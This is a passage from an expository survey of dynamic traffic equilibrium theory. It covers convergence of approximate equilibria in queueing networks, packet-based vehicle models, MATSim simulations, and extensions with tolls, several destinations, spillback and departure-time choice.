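The induction works only if at least one boundary is far away, which is always true until the traffic gets near a steady state. If all remaining boundaries have a point in common, an exact equilibrium that starts at this point never meets another boundary, so the point is a steady state. Labels that are far from every steady state are therefore far from this point, and simple geometry shows that they are also far from at least one of the boundaries. If the boundaries have no point in common, labels can't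 be close to all of them.

A different boundary may become the distant one as the traffic evolves, so the proof divides time into periods and ignores one boundary in each. A period ends when the labels get close to the ignored boundary. Labels can change only at a limited rate, so each period has a minimum length. Since the exact equilibrium reaches a steady state in finite time, only finitely many periods pass before the traffic gets near a steady state.

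Within a period, the traffic stays close to an exact equilibrium of the reduced network. Neither the traffic nor this equilibrium crosses the ignored boundary, so the equilibrium is also exact for the network with that boundary put back. It starts from a slightly different point than the equilibrium we want, but by the continuity theorem the two equilibria stay close. The gap at the end of one period is the starting gap of the next.

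The gap can grow in every period. The argument continues until traffic is within a target distance of a steady state, so a smaller target distance means more periods in which the gap can grow. Olver and colleagues let the target distance go to zero as δ does, but slowly enough that the accumulated gap also goes to zero.

### Staying near steady states

Traffic that is near a steady state has to stay near one. An exact equilibrium that starts close to a steady state reaches one in a time at most proportional to its initial distance from a steady state. On the four roads, for instance, a fastest trip of 6.9 minutes grows back to seven minutes in 12 seconds.

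Once the traffic comes within a small distance $r$ of the steady states, it stays within a larger distance $R$ of them, provided $R$ is large enough compared with $r$. If the traffic begins to move away, an exact equilibrium started from that point is steady again after a time proportional to $r$, and by the argument for periods, the traffic stays close to this equilibrium until then. That time is too short for the traffic to reach distance $R$, so it gets back near the steady states first. Both distances still go to zero with δ.

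This doesn't yet prove convergence, because there can be many steady states. On the four roads, there is a steady state for every journey time from seven to nine minutes. The journey time could creep from seven to nine minutes while traffic is always in a steady state, as happened with the 30 breakdowns. The exact equilibrium stays at seven minutes, so a proof of convergence must also rule out this drift.

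If some boundary is still far enough away, the induction covers this case. Near a journey time of eight minutes, for example, the first three roads always have queues and nobody uses the fourth, so all boundaries can be ignored. In a steady state, the exact labels never move towards a boundary that is already some distance away. The traffic therefore never gets close to the ignored boundary again, and a single reduced network is enough for all later times.

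The hard case is when the labels are close to all remaining boundaries. In this case, Olver and colleagues have to use the strict δ-equilibrium condition directly.

### Why uniqueness of thin flows is not enough

In a steady state, the label of each junction $v$ grows at a constant rate $\lambda_v$ given by a thin flow. Cominetti, Correa and Larré proved that these rates are unique. Without uniqueness, convergence would fail. If the thin-flow equations had a second solution with different rates, following it from the same starting point would give another exact equilibrium, which would move away from the first at a constant speed. This second equilibrium would also be a strict δ-equilibrium for every δ, so no δ could keep all strict δ-equilibria close to $\ell^*$.

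But uniqueness applies only to flows that satisfy the equations exactly, and a strict δ-equilibrium isn't guaranteed to satisfy all of them even approximately. For a road that has a queue only some of the time, Olver and colleagues can at first show only that it carries no more traffic than its capacity permits, up to a small error. The exact equations also determine when the road must be full.

It would also not be enough to show that the traffic moves in almost the right direction, because small errors can add up. If the journey time on the four roads grew by one second per minute instead of staying constant, it would rise from seven minutes to nine in two hours. The theorem covers an unlimited period, so the proof must bound the total error by an amount that doesn't depend on how much time has passed.

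### Counting traffic across a cut

Suppose $\Delta\theta$ minutes have passed since the traffic got near a steady state. Let $\Delta\ell_v$ be how much the label of $v$ has grown in this time. Let $\Delta x_e$ be the amount of traffic that enters road $e$ between the earliest time a driver who sets off at the beginning of the period can reach the start of the road and the earliest time a driver who sets off at the end can. If the flow were exactly steady, $\Delta\ell_v$ would be $\lambda_v\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta x_e$ would be $y_e\Delta\theta$, where $y$ is the thin flow.

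For a road $e=vw$, the capacity limits how much traffic can get through while the label of $w$ grows by $\Delta\ell_w$. Since nobody is more than δ late at $w$,

$$\Delta x_e\le\nu_e(\Delta\ell_w+\delta).$$

If the road has had a queue throughout, it has been working at capacity, and there is a matching lower bound:

$$\Delta x_e\ge\nu_e(\Delta\ell_w-\delta).$$

Traffic also can't appear or vanish at a junction. The amounts counted on the roads into and out of a junction may differ because some drivers are late, but each is late by at most δ, so the difference is at most $2\delta\nu_\Sigma$. None of these errors grows with $\Delta\theta$.

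Now suppose the labels have drifted, so that at some junction the ratio $\Delta\ell_v/\lambda_v$ differs from $\Delta\theta$ by at least $r$. At the origin the ratio is exactly $\Delta\theta$, because the label there is the time of entry. So if the $n$ junctions are sorted by ratio, there must be a gap of at least $r/n$ between two consecutive ratios. Let $S$ be the set of junctions below the gap, and let $z$ be the ratio just above it. Labels in $S$ have grown too slowly compared with those outside.

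A road into $S$ ends at a junction whose label has grown relatively little, so it has had less time to deliver traffic. A road out of $S$ has had more. If all the roads across the cut have permanent queues, then $y_e=\lambda_w\nu_e$ on each, and the two bounds become

$$\Delta x_e\le z\,y_e-\frac rn\lambda_w\nu_e+\nu_e\delta\ \text{ into } S,\qquad \Delta x_e\ge z\,y_e-\nu_e\delta\ \text{ out of } S.$$

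To make the count come out even, Olver and colleagues add an imaginary road from the destination back to the origin, which carries all the traffic round again. In the steady flow $y$, as much traffic then enters $S$ as leaves it. But in the actual flow, the gap means that more has left $S$ than has entered it. The surplus is at least $\frac rn\lambda_{\min}\nu_{\min}$ minus $2\delta\nu_\Sigma$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest label rate and $\nu_{\min}$ now also takes the imaginary road into account. Adding up the permitted errors at the junctions in $S$ gives at most $2n\delta\nu_\Sigma$. So

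$$r\le\frac{2n(n+1)\,\nu_\Sigma}{\lambda_{\min}\nu_{\min}}\,\delta.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $\Delta\theta$, so the labels can drift only by the same small amount over an hour or a year. If they drifted further, the roads would have to deliver more traffic than has arrived. On the four roads, the only cut separates the origin from the destination, and the argument is close to the earlier one about the total wait.

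The lower bound may fail for roads without a permanent queue. Olver and colleagues use the induction to show that only two kinds of these roads can cross the cut. Those that lead into $S$ have a growing queue in the steady state, so $y_e=\lambda_w\nu_e$ still holds, and the upper bound, which doesn't require a permanent queue, is enough. Those that lead out of $S$ carry no traffic in the steady state, so the lower bound is trivially true. This step brings in errors from the smaller networks. These errors may be much larger than δ, but they still go to zero with it.

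### How small does ε have to be?

The theorem doesn't state explicitly how δ has to depend on η, but Olver and colleagues say that the dependence implied by their proof is at least exponential and varies greatly from one network to another. Errors compound because the gap can grow from one period to the next, and because the final error for networks with a given number of boundaries becomes a starting error for those with one more. If the gap only doubled each period, it would still grow by a factor of about a million over 20 periods.

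The true dependence may be far better. On the four roads, the fastest trip eventually stays within ε of its exact length, whatever the drivers do within their tolerance. Olver and colleagues hope for a linear dependence in general, but don't see how to prove it with their present methods. Part of the difficulty is that the continuity theorem has no good explicit rate either. By contrast, explicit bounds are known for static networks whose latencies have a positive minimum slope.

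The estimates in the proof also hold only when δ is below a threshold that depends on the network, and Olver and colleagues don't calculate it. They expect that removing this restriction will be easier than finding the missing rate. For now, a planner who believes that drivers tolerate a loss of one minute can't tell from the theorem whether one minute is below the threshold or, if it is, how far off the forecast could be.

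Finally, the theorem covers only a single commodity with constant inflow. According to Olver and colleagues, the uniqueness and continuity results used in the proof also hold when traffic from several origins heads for the same destination, such as morning traffic into a business district. Neither paper covers drivers with different destinations.

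## Does the convergence hold for individual vehicles?

The convergence theorem is about infinitesimal drivers, but real traffic consists of whole cars. Olver and colleagues argue that the deterministic queueing model's relevance would be in question if equilibria with ever smaller vehicles did not approach the dynamic equilibrium. They prove that these equilibria approach it when all vehicles share an origin and destination. In static games, atomic equilibria also approach Wardrop equilibria as players get smaller. The proof is harder with queues because every car disturbs the queues it joins and new cars keep arriving.

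### The packet model

Olver and colleagues call the vehicles packets, since the model also describes data in a telecommunications network. Each packet has size β. Packets enter at the origin one at a time, $\beta/u_0$ minutes apart, so the inflow rate is $u_0$ for any β.

A road with capacity $\nu_e$ processes one packet at a time and needs $\beta/\nu_e$ minutes for each. The packet then travels for $\tau_e$ minutes before it can start on its next road. Packets that reach a busy road wait in a queue, and the road processes them in the order they arrived. If two packets reach a road at the same moment, the one that entered the network first goes ahead. The packets are at equilibrium if none of them could reach the destination earlier by changing its route while the others keep theirs.

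On the four parallel roads, one unit of traffic was 30 cars, so a single car has size $\beta=1/30$. A car enters every two-thirds of a second, and each road takes two seconds to process a car. A later car can't delay an earlier one here, so we can find an equilibrium by letting the cars choose in order of entry.

The cars start using the 5-minute road after about one minute and the 7-minute road after about five, as in the continuous model. From then on they take the three roads in turn, and every trip takes seven minutes and two seconds. The extra two seconds are the time a road needs to process the car itself. An infinitesimal driver needs no processing time. If the packets are convoys of several cars that always stay together, the difference is larger:

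| Packet | Time between entries | Processing time | Final journey time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cars | 20 seconds | 1 minute | 8 min |
| 10 cars | 6.7 seconds | 20 seconds | 7 min 20 s |
| 1 car | 0.7 seconds | 2 seconds | 7 min 2 s |
| Infinitesimal driver | 0 | 0 | 7 min |

### Turning packets into a continuous flow

To apply the convergence theorem, Olver and colleagues replace each packet with a crowd of infinitesimal drivers of total size β, who all take the packet's route. The drivers leave each road gradually, the first $\beta/\nu_e$ minutes before the last. If the first driver continued without waiting for the others, the crowd would spread out along the route and stop behaving like a packet.

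The early drivers therefore wait at the next junction until the last one arrives, and the whole crowd enters the next road at once. A driver with an amount $y$ of the crowd still behind them waits $y/\nu_e$ minutes. The crowd gathers in the same way at the origin, so it enters every road at exactly the moment the packet would. The continuous model has to allow waiting to make these times match.

At a packet equilibrium, no whole packet can gain by switching. An ε-equilibrium also limits how much one infinitesimal driver could gain by switching alone. Such a driver would need no processing time and would not have to wait for anyone, but the proof shows that these advantages gain the driver at most a constant times β.

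Let $P$ be the fastest route for the last driver in a packet, considered alone. If the packet switched to $P$, its first driver could finish by the last driver's earliest possible time, provided the first driver never waited for the others. Waiting adds at most a constant times β. Because the packet is at equilibrium, switching to $P$ would not make it finish earlier, so on its current route it finishes at most a constant times β after the last driver's earliest possible time.

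The constant can be large, because while a driver waits at a junction, other traffic can get ahead and cause further delay. For a route with $k$ junctions, counting the origin and destination, the total cost of waiting is at most

$$k\,2^k\left(\frac{\nu_\Sigma}{\nu_{\min}}\right)^{k-1}\frac{\beta}{\nu_{\min}}.$$

The other drivers in the packet finish together with the last one, but they entered earlier and might have been able to finish earlier. To bound their loss, Olver and colleagues compare them with the last driver $a_0$ of the packet in front. A packet can always follow the one in front and finish at most $\beta/\nu_{\min}$ minutes after it. Every driver $a$ in the packet also entered after $a_0$, so $\ell_t(\theta_{a_0})\le\ell_t(\theta_a)$. If $c\beta$ is the bound already proved for last drivers, then

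$$d_t(a)\ \le\ d_t(a_0)+\frac{\beta}{\nu_{\min}}\ \le\ \ell_t(\theta_{a_0})+c\beta+\frac{\beta}{\nu_{\min}}\ \le\ \ell_t(\theta_a)+\Bigl(c+\frac1{\nu_{\min}}\Bigr)\beta.$$

The first packet has none in front of it, but a single imaginary driver can take the place of $a_0$.

The crowds therefore form an ε-equilibrium with ε proportional to β. Every ε-equilibrium is a strict δ-equilibrium with δ proportional to ε, so here δ is also proportional to β. By the convergence theorem, the earliest arrival labels at packet equilibria converge uniformly over all time to those of the dynamic equilibrium as β goes to zero. The packets can differ in size, as long as the size of the largest goes to zero.

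When each packet is one car, no driver in these crowds on the four roads loses more than three seconds. The formula for the time lost to waiting gives 56 processing times, or almost two minutes, and going from ε to δ multiplies this by 168. The convergence theorem also gives no explicit rate, so a planner can't use it to calculate how far real cars are from the continuous forecast.

### Experiments with MATSim

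Simulations had suggested this convergence before anyone proved it. MATSim, a widely used traffic simulator, moves individual vehicles through a network in short time steps and has travellers revise their choices repeatedly to find an approximate equilibrium. *Convergence of a Packet Routing Model to Flows Over Time* (Sering, Vargas Koch and Ziemke, 2021) cites experiments that Ziemke and five colleagues published the same year, in which the simulation approached the dynamic equilibrium as the vehicles and time steps shrank together.

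Graf and Harks point out, however, that Otsubo and Rapoport found "significant discrepancies" between Vickrey's continuous model and a discrete version of it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Vickrey's commuters choose when to travel, while the packets here choose only their routes.

### Convergence for fixed routes

Sering and colleagues turned MATSim's traffic rules into a mathematical model and proved that it converges when the routes are fixed in advance. Unlike the theorem for packet equilibria, their result allows any number of commodities, each with its own origin, destination and inflow.

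Time advances in steps of length α. In each step, a road can let out $\nu_e\alpha/\beta$ packets, and if this isn't a whole number, a road with a queue carries the remainder over to the next step. Packets from different roads take turns merging. Sering and colleagues let both α and $\beta/\alpha$ go to zero, so the packets shrink faster than the time steps and the number that can leave a road in each step grows.

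In one of their examples, two streams of traffic share a final road that can carry half a unit per minute. Each stream sends one unit over one minute, and the first stream reaches the shared road half a minute before the second. In the continuous model, half of the first stream gets through before any of the second. The rest of the first stream then shares the road equally with half of the second, and the other half of the second goes last.

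With one packet per stream and one-minute steps, both packets reach the shared road in the same step. The tie-breaking rule lets the second stream go first, so it arrives at minute 4, two minutes before the first stream. With half-minute steps and four packets per stream, two packets of the first stream are already on the shared road when the second stream reaches it. With quarter-minute steps and 16 packets per stream, the result is close to the continuous flow.

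The theorem compares each packet with the infinitesimal driver at the corresponding place in the continuous flow. Their arrival times at any junction differ by at most

$$\sqrt\alpha\,C^K,$$

where $K$ counts the time elapsed in units of half the shortest transit time, and $C$ depends on the network. This bound goes to zero with α for traffic that stops entering after some finite time, but it is very weak late in a rush hour. In the proof, $C$ is more than 14. If the shortest road takes one minute, the bound therefore grows at least 14-fold every 30 seconds. Sering and colleagues note that the experiments suggest there may be a bound that does not grow with time. They also expect a better rate than $\sqrt\alpha$, although it can't be better than linear, since rounding even one transit time to whole steps causes an error proportional to α.

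A theorem about fixed routes can't establish whether packets at equilibrium choose routes similar to those in the continuous model. Sering and colleagues left that question open, and Olver and colleagues answered it for a single commodity.

### When no packet equilibrium exists

With several commodities, a packet game may have no pure equilibrium, so there may be nothing to converge. Sering and colleagues show this with a six-packet game adapted from an example by Ismaili. All six packets start at the same time, and each road lets out one packet per step. Two of the packets, a pursuer and an evader, have different origins and destinations, and each can take a top or a bottom route. The other four have only one route each and pass delays between the pursuer and the evader.

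If both main players take the top route, the evader holds up a packet that would otherwise have delayed the pursuer. The pursuer also holds up a packet, which then reaches a road at the same moment as the evader and goes ahead of it. If the evader takes the bottom route instead, it avoids this delay, and the packet it no longer holds up delays the pursuer. The network is symmetric, which gives these arrival times:

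| Choices | Pursuer arrives | Evader arrives | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both top or both bottom | Step 5 | Step 6 | Evader |
| One top, one bottom | Step 6 | Step 5 | Pursuer |

One of the vehicles can always save one step by switching, so no state is a pure equilibrium. No vehicle can save more than one step, so every state is an additive ε-equilibrium if ε is one step, but no state is one if ε is smaller.

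Smaller packets and shorter steps solve this problem. Sering and colleagues prove that for any network, any inflows that stop after a finite time and any $\varepsilon>0$, some packet size and step length give a game with an ε-equilibrium. They start from a dynamic equilibrium of the continuous model, which exists even with several commodities, and send packets along its routes in the same proportions. The packets' arrival times are almost the same as in the continuous flow, by the fixed-route theorem, and moving one small packet to another route barely changes the travel times. So if a packet could save ε by switching, infinitesimal drivers in the continuous flow could also save time by switching, which is impossible at a dynamic equilibrium.

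This proof shows that one ε-equilibrium is close to a dynamic equilibrium. Other ε-equilibria of the same packet game could be far from it, because the theorem that applies to all ε-equilibria covers only the single-commodity case.

### Results that carry over to packets

One reason to prove convergence is that the continuous model is easier to analyse. For example, its queues stay bounded forever if the inflow is at most the network's capacity, but Olver and colleagues don't see how to adapt the proof directly to packets.

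By the convergence theorem, if the waits at the dynamic equilibrium never exceed some limit, the waits at a packet equilibrium can exceed it only slightly when the packets are small enough. On the four roads, the longest wait is four minutes in the continuous model and less than two seconds longer with individual cars. Olver and colleagues don't calculate how small the packets have to be in general, but they expect that further technical work could remove the restriction.

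A bound on the price of anarchy would carry over in the same way. It would have to use average arrival time, because average journey time at equilibrium can be arbitrarily many times the optimum even in very simple networks. Arrival time is measured from the moment the first driver enters, so it includes the time before a driver's own trip begins.

On the four roads, the dynamic equilibrium looks much worse when measured by travel time than by arrival time. If traffic enters for an hour, the average trip takes 6.9 minutes at the equilibrium, 38% longer than the five minutes it would take if drivers split equally among the three fastest roads from the start. But the average driver enters at minute 30, so the average arrival times are 36.9 and 35 minutes, a difference of only 5%.

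For average arrival time, researchers conjecture that the price of anarchy in the continuous model is exactly $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk showed in 2019 that this follows from another natural conjecture. Olver and colleagues still described the question as open in 2024. A proof would also bound the price of anarchy in the packet model for small enough packets.

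## Which extensions of the queueing model lose stability or leave it unproved?

The convergence proof for queues uses three facts about exact equilibria with one commodity. Journey times are unique, equilibria that start close together stay close, and every equilibrium reaches a steady state in finite time. Tolls, different destinations and roads that fill up each undermine some of these facts:

| Extension | Uniqueness and continuity | Steady state in finite time |
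|---|---|---|
| Tolls | Fail | Not always |
| Several destinations | Fail | Little understood |
| Spillback from full roads | Fail | Not always |

When equilibria are not unique, continuity also fails, because two different equilibria that start from the same empty network do not stay close. Letting drivers choose when to leave causes a different problem with how they adjust from day to day.

Even without these extensions, the theorem covers only drivers' imprecise choices. Olver and colleagues expect that it can also yield results for perturbed transit times and inflow rates, but do not derive them. A similar result for capacities could not hold over unlimited time in every network, because on the four parallel roads even a tiny permanent loss of capacity eventually makes every trip two minutes longer, as a little extra inflow does.

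### Tolls

*Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025) adds fixed road tolls to the model, and drivers minimise travel time plus tolls, with tolls converted into minutes. Without tolls, drivers at equilibrium affect only those who set off after them, but a driver who pays for a fast road can reach a junction ahead of someone who set off earlier on a free road and lengthen that person's wait.

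In one of their examples, two units of traffic enter per minute, and everyone has to use a road that lets through one unit per minute. Drivers can reach it by a road that takes no time but has a toll equivalent to two minutes, or by a free road that takes one minute.

If everyone pays, the wait at the shared road grows by one minute every minute. A driver who sets off at minute $\theta$ pays 2 and waits $\theta$, for a total of $2+\theta$. On the free road, the same driver would drive for one minute and then wait $\theta+1$, for the same total. If nobody pays, traffic first reaches the shared road at minute 1. Everyone's total is then $1+\theta$, and paying the toll would not reduce it. Both patterns are exact equilibria, but each driver's total is a minute higher when everyone pays.

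This depends on the toll being exactly two minutes, since everyone paying is an equilibrium only if the toll is at most two minutes, and nobody paying is an equilibrium only if it is at least two minutes. If drivers have some tolerance, the toll can differ slightly from two minutes. At a toll of 2.05 minutes, both patterns are ε-equilibria if ε is at least three seconds.

When the toll is exactly two minutes, both patterns are ε-equilibria for every ε, so ε-equilibria cannot all converge to the same exact equilibrium. Knowing which pattern the traffic started in does not solve this problem. Suppose everyone pays at first, and then the share who pay falls by $\varepsilon/2$ per minute. Drivers who switch to the free road reach the shared road a minute later than if they had paid, so its queue grows slightly more slowly. The wait still grows by at least $1-\varepsilon$ minutes over any minute,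 so those who still pay lose at most ε. After $2/\varepsilon$ minutes nobody pays, and costs soon settle two minutes below what they would be if everyone still paid. Drivers who tolerate a loss of one second can make this change in two hours.

The convergence theorem rules out such a drift when there is one commodity and no tolls. With tolls, ε-equilibria might still converge up to any fixed time, because the drift slows as ε shrinks.

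Rosner and colleagues also give an example whose equilibrium has infinitely many phases and never reaches a steady state. The toll is now worth one minute, and the toll road also has a queue. The wait there approaches half a minute, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of three in each phase. A phase lasts about half a minute, so after five or six minutes the wait is within a thousandth of a second of its limit, a difference too small for a planner to notice.

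In that example, more traffic enters than the network can carry. Graf and colleagues show that an equilibrium can also fail to reach a steady state in finite time when the network has spare capacity. But they prove that if the inflow is strictly below the network's capacity, all queues stay bounded and their distance from the set of steady states goes to zero.

Their proof needs a new potential, because the one for the model without tolls can decrease. They measure time at the destination instead of the origin. Let $r_v(\varphi)$ be the latest time at which a driver can leave junction $v$ and still finish with an arrival time plus remaining tolls of at most $\varphi$. They then add a correction term to the old potential, which they found with the AI model Astra 6. With this correction, a road $e$ from junction $v$ to junction $w$ adds to the potential at the rate

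$$x'_e\,g(R_e),\qquad g(z)=z-1-\ln z,$$

where $x'_e$ is the rate at which traffic uses the road, and $R_e$ is the growth rate of $r_v$ divided by that of $r_w$. To allow for the road's toll $p_e$, they take the growth rate of $r_v$ at $\varphi$ and that of $r_w$ at $\varphi-p_e$. The function $g$ is zero at $z=1$ and positive everywhere else. On a road with a queue, $R_e$ is 1 exactly when the wait is constant, so any change in the wait increases the potential. The potential is bounded, so these changes must die out.

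They can take forever to do so, because $g(z)$ is only about $(z-1)^2/2$ when $z$ is close to 1, so a slow change adds very little to the potential. Without tolls, the potential cannot grow arbitrarily slowly before the equilibrium is steady.

When there are several steady states, Graf and colleagues cannot rule out that the queues drift among them forever, more and more slowly. They also leave open what happens when the inflow exactly equals the capacity.

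Multiple equilibria are a practical problem for road pricing. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (Graf, Harks and Schwarz, 2026) shows that time-varying tolls can turn almost any pattern of traffic towards a single destination into an equilibrium. But the same tolls may also allow other equilibria, so a planner would still have to check whether drivers could end up in a worse one.

### Several destinations

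In static games, equilibrium latencies are unique even with many commodities, because every equilibrium minimises Beckmann's potential. This potential exists only if drivers affect one another symmetrically. In a queue, drivers delay only those behind them. *Properties of equilibria in transport problems with complex interactions between users* (Iryo and Watling, 2019) identifies this kind of asymmetry as a reason why dynamic models can have several equilibria or an unstable one.

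With a single commodity and no tolls, the order in which drivers enter the network compensates for the asymmetry, because one can construct the equilibrium forwards in time. When drivers have different origins and destinations, a driver with a long approach to a bottleneck can reach it after drivers who set off later. *Multi-Commodity Nash Flows Over Time* (2020) proves that equilibria still exist and describes them using a multi-commodity version of thin flows. But Rosner and colleagues call the characterisation of these equilibria "still wide open".

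In *Multiple equilibria in a dynamic traffic network*, Iryo (2011) constructed a symmetric network with two bottlenecks in which the same demand can lead to different travel times on the links. Iryo (2015) describes this setting as "very special" in *Investigating Factors for Existence of Multiple Equilibria in Dynamic Traffic Network*.

The toll example suggests a simpler network with two equilibria and no tolls. Two groups each send two units of traffic per minute, and two bottlenecks, north and south, each let through one unit per minute. The first group can reach the north bottleneck immediately and then drive for three minutes, or reach the south bottleneck after one minute and then drive for another minute. The second group has the same options with north and south swapped.

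If both groups use the bottleneck they can reach immediately, a driver who sets off at minute $\theta$ needs $\theta+3$ minutes. The other route would take the same time, $1+(\theta+1)+1$ minutes. If both groups use the bottleneck that is a minute away, trips take $\theta+2$ minutes, and again nobody gains by switching. The slow drift from the toll example is also possible here. With a tolerance of one second, drivers can leave the slower equilibrium over two hours and end up with trips two minutes shorter than if they had stayed.

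In general, the most one could hope for is that every ε-equilibrium gets close to some exact equilibrium over any fixed period as ε goes to zero. A forecaster would then need to find all the exact equilibria and could not tell from ε alone which one to expect. The case where everyone is heading for the same destination is much more promising, because the uniqueness and continuity results still hold.

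Specifying how drivers' errors are distributed can restore a single forecast. In *Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and Markl, 2024), drivers choose a road at each junction using predictions with random errors. The equilibrium exists and is unique under certain conditions on the error distribution, even with several commodities. The errors determine how drivers split between equally good roads, whereas an ε-equilibrium allows any split.

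### Spillback

A queue in the deterministic queueing model takes up no space. On a real road, a queue can fill the whole road and block the junction behind it, which is called spillback. *Nash Flows over Time with Spillback and Kinematic Waves* (2018) describes equilibria in a model with spillback, where each road has a storage capacity. Once a road is full, traffic can enter it only as fast as traffic leaves, which may also slow traffic on the roads leading to it.

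Drivers who enter later still cannot overtake those who entered earlier, so one can still construct an equilibrium phase by phase. But Rosner and colleagues note that the equilibrium is no longer unique, and it may never become steady.

*Spillback Changes the Long-Term Behavior of Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queuing Networks* (Ziemke, Sering and Nagel, 2023) gives an example with one origin, one destination and a constant inflow of six units per second, which is less than the network's capacity. At first everyone takes the middle of three routes. This route includes two consecutive roads that let out three and two units per second and hold 60 and 30 units. The first is full after 20 seconds and the second after 30, and drivers start using the other routes.

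Beginning with the drivers who set off at second 50, the same four phases repeat every 18 seconds:

| Length of phase | What changes |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Some drivers leave the middle route after its first road. The second road is no longer full, but the first fills up again. |
| 1 second | All drivers take the middle route, and the blockage spreads back towards the origin. |
| 7 seconds | The second road is full again. |
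| 7 seconds | The first road can let out only two units per second, so some drivers avoid both roads, and the first is no longer full. |

After the last phase, leaving the middle route after its first road becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle starts over. Closing one link on the middle route would make trips much faster and keep the queues constant, as in Braess's paradox.

Ziemke and colleagues found similar cycles in MATSim, which reaches only an approximate equilibrium. This is some evidence that the cycles persist when drivers choose imprecisely. But the cycles became rarer as the simulation became more random, and they eventually disappeared when the researchers averaged over many runs. Averaging would have this effect if the cycles in different runs were out of phase.

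The same problem could prevent ε-equilibria from staying close to the exact one at all times. Suppose imprecise choices made each cycle a hundredth of a second longer. After 900 cycles, or four and a half hours, the traffic would be half a cycle behind the exact equilibrium, and a road that is full in the exact equilibrium might have room. A forecast of the range of the queues could be accurate even if their timing was wrong.

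The existing proof does not work for such a cycle, because its error bound can grow in every period before the steady state, and the cycle would have infinitely many such periods.

### Choosing when to leave

In Vickrey's original model, drivers have only one road and choose when to leave home. All $N$ drivers want to arrive at the same time, but the road lets through only $s$ per minute. A driver who arrives $t$ minutes after the preferred time, or before it if $t$ is negative, has the cost

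$$C(t)=Q(t)+\beta\max\{-t,0\}+\gamma\max\{t,0\}.$$

Here $Q(t)$ is the wait, and β and γ are the costs of being a minute early or late, measured in minutes of waiting.

If all drivers are identical, ε-equilibria of this model converge quickly. Let $m$ be the lowest cost available to a driver at an ε-equilibrium. There must be a queue at every arrival time for which being early or late costs less than $m$, since otherwise someone could arrive then for less than $m$. The road is therefore busy for at least $m(1/\beta+1/\gamma)$ minutes, which cannot be more than the $N/s$ minutes it needs for everybody. Nobody's cost exceeds $m+\varepsilon$, so all drivers arrive within a window of $(m+\varepsilon)(1/\beta+1/\gamma)$ minutes, which must be at least $N/s$. Together these give

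$$m^*-\varepsilon\le m\le m^*,\qquad m^*=\frac{N/s}{1/\beta+1/\gamma},$$

where $m^*$ is the cost at the exact equilibrium. It follows that the wait at each arrival time is within ε of its exact value. For example, if the road needs two hours for everybody, $\beta=1/2$ and $\gamma=2$, a driver who arrives on time waits 48 minutes at the exact equilibrium. If drivers tolerate a loss of one minute, the wait is between 47 and 49 minutes.

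But drivers who adjust from day to day may never reach this equilibrium. Iryo (2019) proves in *Instability of departure time choice problem* that it is unstable under the replicator dynamics, although the same rule leads to equilibrium from almost every starting point in static route choice. An earlier numerical study by Iryo found instability when drivers compare their cost with that of every other departure time.

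One possible cause is that identical drivers at the exact equilibrium are indifferent among all arrival times in the rush hour, so they have no reason to keep their own. Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026), in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, tested this explanation by letting β and γ vary across drivers. They assume that drivers who mind being early the most mind being late the least, as would happen if people differed mainly in how much they value time at home.

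They prove that this model has exactly one equilibrium, in which drivers arrive in order of increasing β and each has a single best arrival time. In their example, 600 drivers use a road that lets through 300 per hour, β ranges from 0.01 to 0.91, and γ from 3 down to 1.2. The first driver arrives about 95 minutes early, the last arrives about 25 minutes late, and the driver who arrives on time waits 35 minutes.

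The equilibrium is nevertheless unstable under every adjustment rule in a large family, which Bar-Gera and colleagues call ordered local pressure-related dynamics. Under these rules, drivers keep the same order every day, assume that yesterday's queue will recur, and leave earlier or later, whichever would have slightly reduced their cost. The size of the shift is unspecified and can differ between drivers.

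Since the order stays the same and the road is always busy, each driver arrives at the same time as the day before. Leaving earlier therefore only makes the wait longer. If $Q_A$ is the wait on one day, $Q_B$ the wait on the next, and $n(t)$ the driver who arrives at time $t$, the family consists of all rules with

$$\bigl(Q_B(t)-Q_A(t)\bigr)\,C'_{n(t)}(t)\ge 0.$$

The derivative $C'_{n(t)}$ describes how this driver's cost would have changed with a slightly later arrival on the first day.

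Suppose an accident makes some waits longer than at the exact equilibrium, and let $t^*$ be the first arrival time at which the excess is greatest. Just before $t^*$, the excess is still rising. At the exact equilibrium, each driver's cost is flat around their arrival time, so a rising excess means a rising cost. The drivers who arrive just before $t^*$ therefore leave earlier the next day, and their waits do not get shorter. Waits change continuously with arrival time, so the wait at $t^*$ does not get shorter either, and the greatest excess never shrinks. A similar argument applies when waits are too short.

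This proves that traffic does not return to the equilibrium, but not that it moves farther away. If all waits stay within η minutes of their equilibrium values, nobody can save more than 2η minutes by changing their departure time. So if the waits stayed off by up to one minute, drivers would still be at an ε-equilibrium with ε = 2 minutes. But if nothing brings the waits back to equilibrium, the errors from new disturbances can add up.

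Other adjustment rules may be more stable. The theorem does not cover drivers who change their order or move to a much better time far from their own. *Stable Day-to-Day Dynamics for Departure Time Choice* (Jin, 2020) proposes a rule that prevents too many drivers from moving to the same attractive times, and this rule leads to stable behaviour. Lamotte and Geroliminis point out that the earlier instability results also apply only to specific rules.

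Bar-Gera and colleagues cite several field studies that found real traffic fairly stable from day to day, after accounting for the weekday, the season and accidents. They consider the gap between this stability and the models unexplained. Models in which drivers ignore small gains sometimes settle down, though possibly far from the exact equilibrium. If drivers are identical and the tolerance is additive, the bound above limits the error in the waits to ε.
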